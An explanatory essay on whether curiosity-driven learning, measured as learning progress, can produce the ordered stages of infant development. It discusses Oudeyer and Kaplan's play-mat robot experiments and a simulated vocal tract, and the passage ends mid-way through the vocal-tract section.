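# Can Curiosity-Driven Learning Produce the Ordered Stages of Infant Development?

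## The hypothesis and the infant development it tries to explain

In curiosity-driven learning, the learner chooses its own activities by some internal measure of how informative they are. In the usual example, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget put a rattle into the hands of a four-month-old infant and watched. When the infant moved, the rattle swung into view and made a noise, which excited the infant into moving more and making more noise. Oudeyer and Smith (2016) retell the episode in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process* to make the point that the infant discovered the goal of making a noise by moving about, rather than starting with it, and ended up shaking the rattle on purpose. Older infants take little interest in rattles, presumably because they already know what a rattle will do.

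Psychologists call this kind of behaviour intrinsically motivated. *Intrinsic motivation* is a drive to do an activity for its own sake, not for a separate reward such as food or praise. The term doesn't explain why the rattle is absorbing at four months and dull later on, or why infants tend to pick up skills in a recognisable order. They make voiced sounds before they produce syllables, and they handle one object before they use it on another. *Emergent tool use in infancy*, a study of thirty infants playing at home, found simple handling of objects at 12 months and more sophisticated, goal-directed tool use at 24.

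The learning progress hypothesis offers one mechanism for both. Kaplan and Oudeyer (2007), in *In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation*, proposed that children act to improve their predictions as fast as possible, and that the structure of infant development is a consequence. The drive stays the same, but the activity it favours changes because, as children practise one activity, their predictions about it have less room to improve, and another activity then offers faster progress. In a particular body, among particular toys and people, this drive should produce ordered stages without a preset timetable.

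Kaplan and Oudeyer argued against two older views. One reduces development to *maturation*, meaning changes in the body, senses or brain that follow growth and don't depend on what the infant practises, controlled by some sort of internal clock. In the other, the child passively absorbs the statistical regularities of its surroundings. Kaplan and Oudeyer accept that adults help by providing opportunities, but they insist that the infant decides which ones to take up.

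Researchers still hold the hypothesis as one of several accounts of curiosity. In *Curiosity and Metacognition*, Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) set it beside theories that treat curiosity as the urge to escape an uncomfortable uncertainty, as a feeling that signals a gap in one's knowledge, or as an emotion, and they regard these accounts as complementary. The assumption that the drive stays constant is separate and open to doubt. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats how the motivation of artificial agents that learn from reward should change over training as something still to be discovered.

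### Learning progress, error and novelty

To predict anything, a learner needs a *sensorimotor model*: a learned mapping between motor commands and their perceived effects. The learner can use it to predict the effect of a command, or to find a command that should achieve a goal. The *prediction error* is the gap between what the learner expected an action to cause and what it observed. *Learning progress* is the recent rate at which a learner's errors in an activity are falling. Kaplan and Oudeyer write it as the difference between two averages:

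p(t) = ⟨e(t − θ)⟩ − ⟨e(t)⟩

Here ⟨e(t)⟩ is the mean error over the learner's most recent predictions in the activity, and ⟨e(t − θ)⟩ is the same mean θ time steps earlier. If p is positive, the learner is improving. If p is zero, the learner either has mastered the activity or is failing to learn it, and it treats both cases the same when choosing what to do next.

The robot has to compare its prediction errors within one kind of activity. Kaplan and Oudeyer describe a robot that pools all its errors and, as a result, alternates between jumping at random against walls and sitting completely still. Jumping is very hard to predict and stillness very easy, so each switch from jumping to stillness registers as an enormous fall in error, although the robot has learned nothing.

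Psychologists had long been close to this idea. In the 1950s some of them proposed that people have a drive to explore or manipulate, like hunger. Robert White objected in 1959 that the tendency to explore, unlike hunger, is never satisfied. In the 1960s Daniel Berlyne and J. McVicker Hunt suggested that people seek an intermediate level of novelty or incongruity. Kaplan and Oudeyer think this description is roughly right but too imprecise to guide a learner, because it doesn't specify what counts as intermediate. They think these activities attract people because errors fall fastest there, so they propose measuring that decrease directly. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already built this principle into a machine-learning architecture in 1991, but had not tried it in complex environments.

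The obvious alternatives to learning progress are simpler, but each has a problem. A learner that seeks out its largest prediction errors will end up with the noisiest thing in the room, while one that seeks out its smallest errors will hardly move. Novelty seeking, the preference for whatever the learner has met least often, looks more promising, but Oudeyer (2018) objects in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that many situations keep producing novelty or surprise even though nobody can learn them, because their causes are hidden or they are random. For example, each pattern of raindrops on a window is new, but hours of watching do not make the next one easier to predict. Oudeyer allows that the mechanisms could be combined, with novelty or surprise guiding attention from moment to moment and learning progress guiding the choice of games and goals over much longer periods.

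A learner can also measure its progress by how much better it gets at reaching goals it sets for itself, rather than at making predictions. This is called *competence progress*. Desvaux and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based exploration, which aims to improve a model of the world, from competence-based exploration, in which the learner invents and pursues goals.

In *motor babbling*, the learner issues random motor commands and observes the results. In *goal babbling*, it picks a possible effect, such as a certain sound or hand position, and tries to produce it. Goals can also come from watching others. In *emulation*, the learner tries by its own means to reproduce a result that another agent produced.

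A *progress niche* is an activity that currently yields high learning progress for a given learner. Playing with a rattle is a progress niche for a four-month-old but not for an older infant. It gradually stops being one as the infant plays and has less left to learn from it.

### Four activities, worked through

Kaplan and Oudeyer illustrate the mechanism with an idealised learner facing four activities, each with its own learning curve. The numbers below are invented so that we can calculate what the learner would do. The learner's error on each activity depends only on n, the number of trials it has spent on that activity.

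| Activity | Error after n trials | Error at the start | Progress per trial at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Fast to learn | 0.8·exp(−n/50) | 0.8 | 0.016 |
| Slow to learn | 0.9·exp(−n/200) | 0.9 | 0.0045 |
| Pure noise | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Progress is the steepness of the error curve, which is 0.016·exp(−n/50) for the fast activity and starts at 0.0045 for the slow one. A learner that always chooses the activity with the highest progress therefore starts on the fast one. It stays there until progress drops to 0.0045, which happens at n = 50·ln(0.016/0.0045), or about 63 trials. By then the error on the fast activity has fallen from 0.8 to about 0.23.

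From that point the learner alternates between the two activities, because each trial on one lowers the progress available there and makes the other slightly more attractive. To keep the two rates of progress equal, the learner must divide its practice in proportion to the constants 50 and 200, so it spends roughly 20 per cent of its time on the fast activity and 80 per cent on the slow one. An observer would see one activity take up all the learner's time, and then the other predominate while the first continues.

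The rival learners behave differently on the same four curves. An error seeker begins with the slow activity, because its error of 0.9 is the largest, and soon adds the fast one. After about 57 trials, it has brought both errors just under 0.7. Noise now has the largest error and always will, so the error seeker practises only noise from then on, leaving both skills half-learned. An error avoider never leaves the activity it already knows. A novelty seeker that picks whatever it has practised least gives each activity, including noise, a quarter of its time and shows no stages.

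The example favors the progress seeker by assuming that it already knows how fast it improves at each activity. A real learner must try activities to find this out, so working versions of the idea choose activities partly at random. The example also treats the activities as independent, but learning to control an arm changes what a learner can learn to do with a stick.

The order depends on one activity being faster to learn than the other, since the drive itself contains no instruction to take the fast one first. If both had the same learning curve, the learner would alternate between them from the start. So whoever decides which activities a simulated infant can attempt, and how hard each one is for its body, also influences the order.

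### Stages, waves and self-organisation

A *developmental trajectory* is the sequence of behaviours one learner goes through over a long period. A *developmental stage* is a stretch of a trajectory in which one kind of behaviour predominates. This definition is weaker than Piaget's. His stages come in a fixed order, each building the last into a higher form of thought, and he took them to be universal.

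The psychologist Robert Siegler compared that picture to a staircase, in which the child thinks in one way for a while and then abruptly moves up to a higher way. In his book *Emerging Minds* he instead proposed *overlapping waves*, in which the same child has several strategies at once and gradually uses some more and others less, as new ones appear and old ones drop out. Time's *Learning Doesn't Progress the Way You Think It Does* quotes his description of this as "a gradual ebbing and flowing of the frequencies of alternative ways of thinking".

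The support comes largely from microgenetic studies, in which researchers observe children at short intervals while a skill is changing. About fifty had been done in the decade before Science News' *Learning in Waves*, and a consistent finding was that children who discover a better strategy often go back to the worse one for a while. The progress seeker choosing among four activities, which settles into a lasting 20 to 80 split, behaves more like these children than like a learner who finishes one stage before moving to the next.

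A third view, presented by Smith and Thelen (2003) in *Development as a dynamic system*, treats the infant as a system of many parts, coupled to one another and to the surroundings. No single part has causal priority, and behaviour does not follow a plan. In their example, an infant who wants to cross the room is strong enough to get onto hands and knees but not balanced enough to walk, and crawling is the solution that body and floor allow. Crawling stays stable for months, then loses its stability as walking becomes possible. On their account, neither the genes nor the nervous system contains a programme for crawling.

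They apply the same reasoning to one of Piaget's best-known findings. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant reaches for it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a short delay, infants of 8 to 10 months reach back to A, but infants older than 12 months do not. Piaget concluded that only the older infants know that objects exist independently of their own actions.

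Experimenters can make the A-not-B error go away. If an infant sits for the A trials and then stands for the B trial, it searches correctly even at 8 months. Adding or removing wrist weights between the A and B trials has the same effect. Smith and Thelen explain the error as a competition between the sight of the toy vanishing at B, which fades during the delay, and the memory of earlier reaches to A, which builds up over trials. A change in the feel of the body weakens that memory. An apparent stage in what infants know can therefore come and go with posture, which makes it hard to infer stages directly from behaviour.

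These pictures are not mutually exclusive. *Evidence for an inhibitory-control theory of the reasoning brain* describes cognitive development as overlapping waves within a non-linear dynamic system, and Smith is an author of both the 2003 paper and the 2016 paper on curiosity. There is still some tension, because if no element has causal priority, it is odd to single out one drive as the source of order. Oudeyer and Smith address this by treating curiosity as one ingredient, which produces stages only by interacting with the body, the other learning mechanisms, and the physical and social surroundings.

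Infants reach motor milestones in a fairly consistent order but at widely varying ages. For the *WHO Motor Development Study* (2006), fieldworkers followed 816 children in Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States between 4 and 24 months of age. About 90 per cent reached five milestones, from sitting without support to walking alone, in a common sequence. The sixth milestone, crawling on hands and knees, was less consistent, and 4.3 per cent of the children never did it. Children first walked alone at ages ranging from 8.2 months at the 1st percentile to 17.6 months at the 99th. *Potential environmental factors influencing the occurrence of bottom shuffling in ordinary infants* reports that some infants learn to sit before they can turn over.

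It is much harder to establish whether a skill appears all at once or comes and goes before it becomes stable. Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008), in *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, took daily records of 32 motor skills over the first 18 months of life and removed observations to simulate visits every 2 to 31 days. Skills that came and went in the daily records seemed to appear all at once in the reduced ones, and intervals longer than a week badly distorted the pattern of development. One infant switched between standing and not standing 21 times over several weeks, but monthly visits would have shown a single transition.

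This kind of mistake can affect theories. Developmental psychologists long described a sudden spurt in word learning at around 18 months, and they built theories of a cognitive change to explain it. A later analysis, which Adolph and colleagues cite, found that most children's vocabulary growth speeds up gradually, without a spurt. Monthly visits like the WHO's can support a claim about which milestone usually comes first, but they are poor evidence for stages in any stronger sense.

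### What a model has to show

Nearly every learner improves with practice, so a robot's final skill shows very little about infants. At a minimum, the same kinds of behaviour should predominate in the same order across many runs, with recordings frequent enough to reveal a different pattern. Even a consistent order would not identify its cause. Oudeyer and Smith warn that the regular, stage-like development of their own play-mat robot could be mistaken for maturation. Likewise, orderly development in an infant does not prove that curiosity drives it.

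Individual runs of a model should also differ. Some infants skip crawling or sit early, and a model in which every learner follows an identical path misses this variation. Group averages can hide it too. Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structure and Change*, followed older children, aged 4 to 17, and found overlapping periods of change that differed from one mental process to another. In one of their studies, which tested young children repeatedly, the group pattern described individual children only approximately. Much of the evidence on infants should be read with the same caution. The thirty infants observed at home were ten at each of three ages, so nobody followed any one infant from handling objects to using tools. A simulated learner that sometimes reverses two neighbouring steps, where infants also reverse them, is better evidence than one that merely varies.

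The sequence must also fit infant data that the builders did not use to tune the model. This is the hardest condition for outsiders to check. If builders know that infants grasp before they use tools, and build a world in which grasping is easy and tool use is hard, a progress seeker will follow the infant order almost automatically. The match is stronger evidence when the difficulties have an independent source, such as the physics of a real body or a vocal tract modelled on anatomy, or when the model reproduces details of infant behaviour that nobody had in mind when designing it.

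Finally, the order should disappear when the builders remove curiosity. The standard test is a *random-choice control*, a comparison run in which the learner picks activities or goals at random and everything else stays the same. In the earlier example with four activities, this control removes the order in which the learner spends time on the activities, but not the order in which it masters them. If an activity counts as mastered when its error falls to 0.2, the progress seeker masters the fast activity after about 93 total trials and the slow one after about 440. A learner choosing at random among the four needs about 280 and 1,200. It is far slower but masters them in the same order, because the fast activity is easier for any learner.

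Comparing a curious learner with one that chooses at random can miss what curiosity contributes if the comparison covers only final skill, or even the sequence in which skills appear. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports an example. Ten robots went through 60,000 rounds of learning at each of three levels of curiosity. Those with no curiosity could perform about as well on new tasks as the fully curious ones, but they developed significantly more slowly. This is good evidence that curiosity speeds up learning, but it leaves open whether curiosity produces any order in development.

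The infant data have the same problem. Milestone charts record when a child first manages something, and a child who practised at random could learn skills in that order because some are harder than others. The hypothesis makes a more distinctive prediction about how infants spend their time from week to week. They should drop an activity once they stop improving at it.

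## A robot on a play mat

A robot's builders can log its every action and error, so they can easily check whether it drops an activity once it stops improving at it. Between 2004 and 2007, researchers at Sony's Computer Science Laboratory in Paris built a robot with this tendency and put it on a baby's play mat. Oudeyer and Kaplan introduced the algorithm, *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, in a 2004 paper of the same name, describing it as a drive that pushes a robot towards the situations in which it makes the most learning progress. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gave the full account.

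### How the algorithm chooses an action

At each step the robot has a list of numbers from its sensors and a list of numbers it can send to its motors. It uses both lists to predict its next sensor readings. The channels have no labels, so at the start the program treats camera and microphone readings the same way. The robot stores every experience as an *exemplar*, which records the situation, the action and what followed.

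The four activities in the worked example were defined in advance, but a robot has to work out for itself what counts as one activity. If it treats everything as one activity, it behaves like the wall-jumping robot described earlier. Kaplan and Oudeyer also describe the opposite mistake, which is to measure progress separately for each exact action. Many learners can predict the result of an exact repetition after seeing it once, so such a robot would squash a plastic toy on the floor a few times, stop making progress, and typically never try squashing it on the sofa.

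The algorithm avoids both mistakes by grouping exemplars into *regions*. It starts with a single region that covers everything the robot could sense and do. When a region holds more than a set number of exemplars, the algorithm splits it in two at a threshold value on one channel. It chooses the split that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible, measured by the smallest sum of variances, weighted by the number of exemplars in each half. For example, if the robot's mouth closes on something only when its head points left, a split on head direction will separate successful bites from failed ones. The algorithm then applies the same rule to each half. Regions become finest where the robot practises most, because it collects most of its exemplars there.

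Each region has its own predictor. In these experiments, the predictor finds the stored exemplar closest to the present situation and action, and predicts the same outcome. After each action, the program squares the difference between the predicted and observed readings and appends the result to the region's list of errors. Consecutive entries may be hours apart if the robot did other things in between. When the program splits a region, both halves inherit past errors, so neither starts with an empty list.

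The program measures progress with the formula given earlier, but separately for each region. With the usual settings, a smoothing parameter of 25 and a time window of 15, the program averages the latest 26 errors in a region and subtracts the result from the same average taken 15 predictions earlier:

⟨e(t)⟩ = [e(t) + e(t − 1) + … + e(t − 25)] / 26

L(t) = ⟨e(t − 15)⟩ − ⟨e(t)⟩

Here t counts predictions within the region, and L is the region's learning progress. The two averages share eleven errors, which cancel out, so L depends only on the difference between the latest 15 errors and the 15 from 26 to 40 predictions back. If the errors fall steadily by 0.01 per prediction, L is 0.15.

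The averaging matters because errors in a noisy region fluctuate. If they vary independently around a fixed level, the robot is learning nothing, and L varies around zero with about a fifth of the spread of the individual errors. If the program compared single errors instead, L's spread would be nearly seven times as large. Even with averaging, an activity the robot cannot learn will sometimes seem to show a little progress by chance. The robot then tries it, adds more errors to the list, and the apparent progress disappears.

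To choose an action, the robot samples possible actions, finds the region each would fall into given its current sensor readings, and takes the one whose region has the highest L. Sometimes it acts at random instead. Oudeyer and colleagues give 35 per cent as the typical share of random actions, though they used 15 per cent in the simulation described next. In *The Playground Experiment* (2004), the first report of the mat experiment, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues typically used 20 per cent. A region the robot has stopped visiting keeps its last value of L, and if that value was low, only a random visit is likely to change it.

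The robot also looks only one action ahead. Standard reinforcement-learning methods, which train an agent to maximise long-term reward, would let it go through several dull steps to reach a rewarding activity. Oudeyer and colleagues left these methods out to make the results easier to interpret, and they acknowledge that a learner in the real world can't always reach a progress niche directly.

### A toy that reacts to sound

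The first test in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007) used a simulated robot, a box on two wheels in a room with a toy. At each step the robot sets the speed of each wheel and the frequency of a sound, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then tries to predict its distance from the toy. That distance is all it senses. The toy reacts in one of three ways, depending on the sound's frequency. Cheng gives the frequency bands in slides on the paper, along with the number of exemplars at which a region splits, 250.

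| Sound frequency | What the toy does | Predicting its distance | When the robot concentrates on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | Moves at random | Impossible | Never |
| 0.34 to 0.66 | Stops | Learnable, but depends on both wheel speeds | From about step 3,000 |
| 0.67 to 1 | Jumps to the robot | Trivial, always close to zero | From about step 250 to step 3,000 |

The robot went through three phases in 5,000 steps. For the first 250 steps there was only one region, so every action had the same expected progress and the robot made all the sounds equally often. The program then made its first cut at a frequency of 0.35, very close to the boundary between the sounds that set the toy moving at random and all the others. After that, the robot concentrated on the sounds that make the toy jump to it, because its errors there were falling fast. Once those errors levelled out near zero, it switched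 to the sounds that stop the toy and began to vary its wheel speeds, learning how they change its distance from the toy. The program now made cuts on the wheel speeds as well.

Oudeyer and colleagues compared this robot with two others that differed only in how they chose actions. One took the action with the largest expected error, and the other acted at random. Every 100 actions, the researchers froze each robot's learning and measured its prediction error on a separate set of examples. These examples all used sounds that stop the toy, because the other sounds leave nothing complicated to learn.

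At first the random robot did best. A third of its actions happened to use the right sounds, while the error seeker spent its time on the randomly moving toy and the curious robot on the jumping one. After about 3,000 actions the curious robot's error dropped suddenly, and it levelled off at 0.09 by about 5,000. The random robot's error levelled off at 0.096 after about 11,000 actions. Over 100 repeats, the curious robot reached its plateau about 2.6 times faster than the random robot. The gain in final accuracy was small. In the plotted runs the curious robot's final error was 0.006 lower, and the standard deviation of its final error across repeats was 0.009.

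The curious robot learned faster partly because, after the switch, it devoted 85 per cent of its actions to sounds that stop the toy. It also needed fewer actions with those sounds to reach its plateau, about 1,900 against the random robot's 3,700 by a rough count from these figures. This suggests that it chose more informative wheel speeds as well.

But learning that the toy jumps to the robot does not help the robot predict what its wheel speeds do, so it would have finished sooner if it had started with the harder problem. The easy activity came first only because it offered faster progress. Developmental psychologists usually mean a different kind of order, in which the later skill needs the earlier one. Oudeyer and colleagues begin from that kind of order when they observe that children start learning to stand only once they can crawl and sit.

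The researchers also built the three levels of difficulty into the room, so the algorithm should have progressed from easy to hard if it worked at all. There was only one switch between focused activities. They then used a physical robot to see whether a longer sequence would appear.

### The play mat

The physical robot was an AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot dog. It could not walk around, but the researchers gave it three ready-made movements, or *motor primitives*, each controlled by one or two numbers. It could turn its head (pan and tilt), bash with a front leg (strength and angle), or crouch and bite in the direction it was facing (depth). Three sensors gave yes-or-no readings of whether a tagged object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of its nose.

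The experiment had two versions, and the published counts come from only one. The version in the 2007 paper had one toy to bite, one to bash, and no second robot. In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) gave the robot a voice, with two more numbers for pitch and length, and two more sensors for the pitch and length of any sound it heard. The mat held an elephant's ear that the robot could bite and a hanging soft toy that it could bash but not reach with its mouth. They also added a second AIBO, which they call the adult, and placed it too far away for the learner to bite or bash. They programmed the adult to repeat the learner's sounds at a lower pitch, but only if the learner looked at it while vocalising.

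Each action took about a second, and the robot then waited until everything was still before choosing another. Because the toys were always in the same state when an action began, their behaviour was much easier to learn. Even so, a robot acting at random would discover very little. To detect that the hanging toy swings, for instance, it would have to bash in the right direction and face the toy at the same time.

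Both papers report several runs on the physical robot, lasting from about half a day to nearly a day. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a typical run in four stages, numbered 0 to 3. In stage 0 the robot moved at random and hardly affected anything around it, much as in motor babbling. In stage 1 it used one part of its body at a time. It tried to bite in all directions, then just looked around, vocalised in all directions, went back to biting, and finally bashed. Sometimes it looked steadily at a particular object but did the wrong thing to it, such as trying to bite the adult robot or barking at the elephant's ear. Oudeyer and Kaplan say this stage occurs because the results of an action are easier to predict when the robot uses only one part of its body.

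In stage 2 the robot matched actions to objects. It bit the ear and bashed the hanging toy, often successfully, though nobody had set it these tasks. Psychologists would say that it had found the objects' *affordances*, or what each object lets it do. Biting the ear gave it something to learn, but biting something out of reach did not, because nothing happened and it could predict this perfectly. In stage 3 it turned to vocalising at the adult and listening to the imitations. This stage came last because vocalising took longer to learn. A bite either succeeds or fails, whereas the pitch and length of a sound can take any value in a range.

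In the version without the adult, the plotted run had seven peaks of activity after the initial random phase. The robot first looked around, then bit in all directions, then bashed in all directions. Next it moved its head around one of the objects, learning how the object came in and out of view. It then bit the bitable toy in two separate periods, and finally bashed the bashable one. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that the robot took up the activities in order of how many numbers are needed to control them, which is two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing. They had fixed those numbers when they designed the movements.

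### How often the order held

In the 2006 paper, Oudeyer and Kaplan report, without giving counts, that in most runs the robot went from acting on the wrong objects to acting on the right ones and then to vocalising at the adult. They add that no two runs were identical, the number of stages varied a little, and intermediate stages sometimes came in a different order.

Oudeyer and colleagues needed more runs to get counts than the robot could do, since each run took nearly a day. They recorded several thousand of the robot's actions and their results, trained a second program to predict the results, and used this program in place of the physical mat. This works only because the toys return to rest after every action. They then ran the curious learner 200 times in this simulation, which had no adult robot.

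The researchers looked for runs in which looking around came first, undirected biting came before biting the right object, and undirected bashing came before bashing the right object. The whole sequence appeared in 68 of the 200 runs (34 per cent). The definition didn't specify whether biting or bashing should come first, and adding that requirement could only have lowered the figure. Most runs fitted the sequence when they ignored looking around. Biting the right object came before bashing the right object in a large majority of runs.

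All 200 runs reached a period of repeated successful biting, but 44 of them (22 per cent) never reached one of repeated successful bashing. The paper also plots two unusual runs. In one, the robot concentrated on bashing before biting, though it still began each without a target. In the other, it was bashing the right toy before it had concentrated on anything else.

Oudeyer and colleagues consider 34 per cent high, given how many sequences are possible. A simple calculation supports their view. If the five kinds of focused activity each occurred once in random order, looking would come first in a fifth of runs and each of the other two conditions would hold in half of them, so the full sequence would appear in 5 per cent of runs.

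But curiosity may not fully explain the difference. The program starts with one region and cuts it into smaller ones, so it always forms broad categories, such as biting in any direction, before narrow ones, such as biting while facing the elephant's ear. Some tendency to go from undirected to directed action could therefore come from the splitting alone. The opening random phase certainly does, because every action has the same expected progress when there is only one region.

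The control for the play-mat experiment was a robot that picked its actions at random. It had no phases, only flat curves, so it can't show whether the drive produces the order of the phases. In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in *The Playground Experiment*, well-aimed bites and bashes in the last phase were at times 30 times more frequent than under random choice. This shows that the drive concentrates the robot's activity on actions that work. To find out whether it also produces the order, one would want a robot that forms the same regions but chooses among them at random, concentrating on each for a while.

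Infants also vary in the order they develop skills, and some crawl before they sit while others do the reverse. Oudeyer and Smith explain this variation through self-organisation. They argue that the usual sequence is an *attractor*, a path that a changing system tends to settle into from many starting points. A system can have several attractors, some stronger than others, and here their strength depends on how much learning progress they offer. Chance events or small physical differences can put a learner on a less common path, even if it has the same mechanism and starting settings as other learners. Oudeyer and Smith therefore expect both a typical order and individual exceptions, and they count such exceptions in the model's favour.

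This is a reasonable answer to anyone who expects every run to be the same, but it is weak evidence for curiosity, because almost any learner with some randomness will produce a typical order with exceptions. Another problem is that the robots were much less regular than the infants, at least on the available figures. About 90 per cent of the children in the WHO study reached five motor milestones in a common order, but only a third of the simulated robots followed the full sequence, although they all had the same body and the same toys. The comparison is rough, because the WHO recorded when children first managed something and the robot study recorded what the learners concentrated on.

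Under this mechanism, two activities should swap order most often when they offer similar progress at the start, and rarely when one is much faster to learn. So infants who sit and crawl in different orders should be improving at similar rates in both. The robot papers mention crawling and sitting only as a parallel and include no measurements of how fast infants improve at either.

### Communication as one more thing to learn

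The adult robot was there to test an idea about language. Oudeyer and Kaplan consider three possible reasons why children put so much effort into learning to communicate. An inborn drive to communicate wouldn't, in their view, explain why children go on to ever more complex skills after learning the basics. If children communicated to get food or comfort, one would expect them to stop learning once they could get what they needed. Oudeyer and Kaplan prefer the third explanation, that children explore whatever they can learn from and discover along the way that other people are an especially rich source of learning.

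The robot is meant to show that this could work. It has no drive to communicate, and at first it treats the adult as just another object. It still ends up vocalising at the adult and listening to the replies.

Oudeyer and Kaplan raise an obvious objection themselves, that the robot's voice is a dedicated channel for communication and affects only the adult. They reply that the robot starts without this information, since its voice is just two of seven unlabelled numbers. They also concede that they designed the body and the surroundings to make communication special for a learner of this kind. But they still see an important difference between the robot's motivation and an inborn drive to communicate, because that motivation also leads the robot to bite and bash. They think the evolution of a general drive to learn is much easier to justify than that of a drive specific to communication.

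The reply counters the claim that a learner *must* have a special drive to start vocalising at others, but it gives less support to the idea that the robot discovered communication. To the algorithm, the adult is an object that gives a varied but learnable response when the robot faces it and makes a sound. A toy piano that played a matching note under the same conditions would have worked equally well. Oudeyer and Kaplan themselves call the result "a primitive form of vocal interaction", not linguistic communication. The sounds have no meaning, and the robot never gains new ways of sensing or acting.

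The adult always follows the same rule, so the robot will eventually predict its replies as well as it can. Progress will then fall to zero, and under the algorithm the robot should lose interest in the adult, just as it did in the elephant's ear. Vocalising may be the last stage partly because the researchers had put nothing harder on the mat. Children don't lose interest in talking, and Oudeyer and Kaplan's explanation is that real conversation keeps offering new challenges, first in the sounds and later in what they mean. They did not build that into the experiment. Later experiments, which Oudeyer and Smith summarise, replaced the two-number voice with a realistic model of the vocal tract.

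### How close this comes to infancy

Oudeyer and Kaplan state that the experiment "is not intended to be a model of child development". They call it a metaphor that can help people think about how curiosity might shape development, or, in the 2007 paper, a "tool for thoughts". Oudeyer and colleagues also apply the idea directly to infants, for instance to suggest why babies imitate different things at different ages, but they present this as speculation.

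They compare the mat to the ones on which two- or three-month-old babies learn their first skills, while noting that the robot's body is much more limited. The differences matter for the order of the stages. An infant of that age has to learn how to swing an arm, but the robot could bash and bite from the beginning, with a lower-level program working the motors. It only had to learn where to aim these actions. Visual tags marked the objects, so it didn't have to learn to tell a toy from the background. Anyone who wants to use the robot to explain, for example, why infants reach before they grasp would first have to remove much of this help.

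The stages also depend on who describes them. In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer and colleagues divide a run into five phases and say in a footnote that they did this to simplify the explanation. Oudeyer and Kaplan divide theirs into four stages, with a new stage beginning when a behaviour first becomes significantly more common than chance. Older behaviours can continue, so these stages look more like Siegler's overlapping waves than Piaget's staircase. For the 200 simulated runs, the researchers used fixed thresholds for the height and width of a peak instead of judgement, which makes the counts easier to trust than the descriptions of single runs.

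They also interpret the stages using Piaget's terms *assimilation*, which means fitting a new situation into what one can already do, and *accommodation*, which means changing what one does when the fit is poor. In this interpretation, the robot assimilates when it bites at everything and accommodates when it learns to bite only what it can reach. This description would also fit almost any learner that starts with a general action and then narrows it down, whether or not it is curious.

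The biggest difference from infant development is the timescale. At one action per second, half a day allows for at most about 43,000 actions, and the researchers plotted the robot's behaviour in windows of 100 or 200 actions, or about two to three minutes. The robot's body doesn't grow during a run, whereas an infant changes a great deal in the months between first handling objects and using them as tools. A run on the mat could just as well represent a single afternoon of play. Kaplan and Oudeyer open their paper with an example on that scale, in which an eight-month-old plays with a toy car, bangs it on the floor for a while, loses interest, and goes off to tear up a magazine. The robot experiment suggests a plausible reason why the child left the car. To explain the order of skills over the first two years, the same drive would have to work across months in which the child's body is also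 changing, and the experiment didn't test that.

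## Learning to use a voice

The play-mat robot could set only the pitch and length of its sounds, so it could not produce a vowel or a syllable. Infants have to coordinate breath, vocal folds, jaw, tongue and lips, and they practise for months before their sounds resemble speech. Moulin-Frier, Nguyen and Oudeyer (2014), in *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines*, gave a curious learner a simulated vocal tract to see whether it would develop vocal skills in the same order as infants.

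### The first year of vocal sounds

Infants seem to enjoy making sounds for their own sake. In the nineteenth century, Hippolyte Taine described a child who discovered the sound "mm" by blowing noisily with closed lips and was amused by it. Moulin-Frier and colleagues retell the episode and take their outline of the first year from the developmental researchers D. Kimbrough Oller and Patricia Kuhl.

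| Approximate age | What is new |
|---|---|
| Birth to 3 months | Squeals, growls and yells |
| 3 to 7 months | Vowel-like sounds |
| 7 months | Canonical babbling: well-timed syllables such as "bababa" |
| 10 months | Sounds begin to reflect the surrounding language |
| 12 months | First words |

In their first three months, infants seem to be learning *phonation*, making the vocal folds vibrate to produce a voice. Oller considers part of the developmental order logical, because nobody can master vowel-like sounds without first mastering phonation. Any learner, curious or not, would have to follow that part of the order.

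Recent recordings of infants support the outline's account of canonical babbling but make the earlier stages look less distinct. Researchers now use *protophones* for all the speech-like sounds that come before words, from squeals and growls to babbled syllables. The term excludes cries. *Acoustic Correlates and Adult Perceptions of Distress in Infant Speech-Like Vocalizations* reviews evidence that young infants produce many protophones, though many people had assumed they did little but cry. In one study, infants two to four days old made 2.7 protophones per minute, and in another, protophones made up about two-thirds of all vocalisations in the first two months.

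*Adult responses to infant prelinguistic vocalizations are associated with infant vocabulary* reports that by three months infants typically produce squeals, growls, whispers, raspberries, full vowels and some primitive syllables. Canonical babbling, with its quick transitions between consonant and vowel, follows at around seven months. Infants keep making the older sounds after that. In *Perspectives on the origin of language*, Long, Ramsay and colleagues (2022) coded squeals and growls in recordings of infants aged 7.5 to 12 months. Infants therefore mainly add new sounds to the old ones, as in Siegler's overlapping waves, and a model in which each kind of sound replaced the last would fit this sequence badly.

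### A simulated vocal tract

When a person speaks, the vibrating vocal folds produce a buzz, and the shape of the vocal tract strengthens some of the buzz's frequencies. These are called *formants*. Vowels differ mainly in the lowest two, F1 and F2. Opening the jaw raises F1, and moving the tongue forward tends to raise F2.

Moulin-Frier and colleagues used a speech synthesizer that computes the formants from the shape of the vocal tract. Its shapes come from a statistical analysis of images of a human speaker. The learner controls nine settings. Seven change the shape of the tract (the first is roughly the height of the jaw, and the third moves the tongue forward or back), one sets the air pressure at the vocal folds, and one sets how far the voice is switched on. Each vocalisation lasts 800 milliseconds. The learner gives each setting one target value for the first 250 milliseconds and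 another for the rest, so a complete command has 18 numbers.

The settings move towards their targets gradually, like a weight on a heavily damped spring:

ẍ + 2ζω₀ẋ + ω₀²(x − m) = 0

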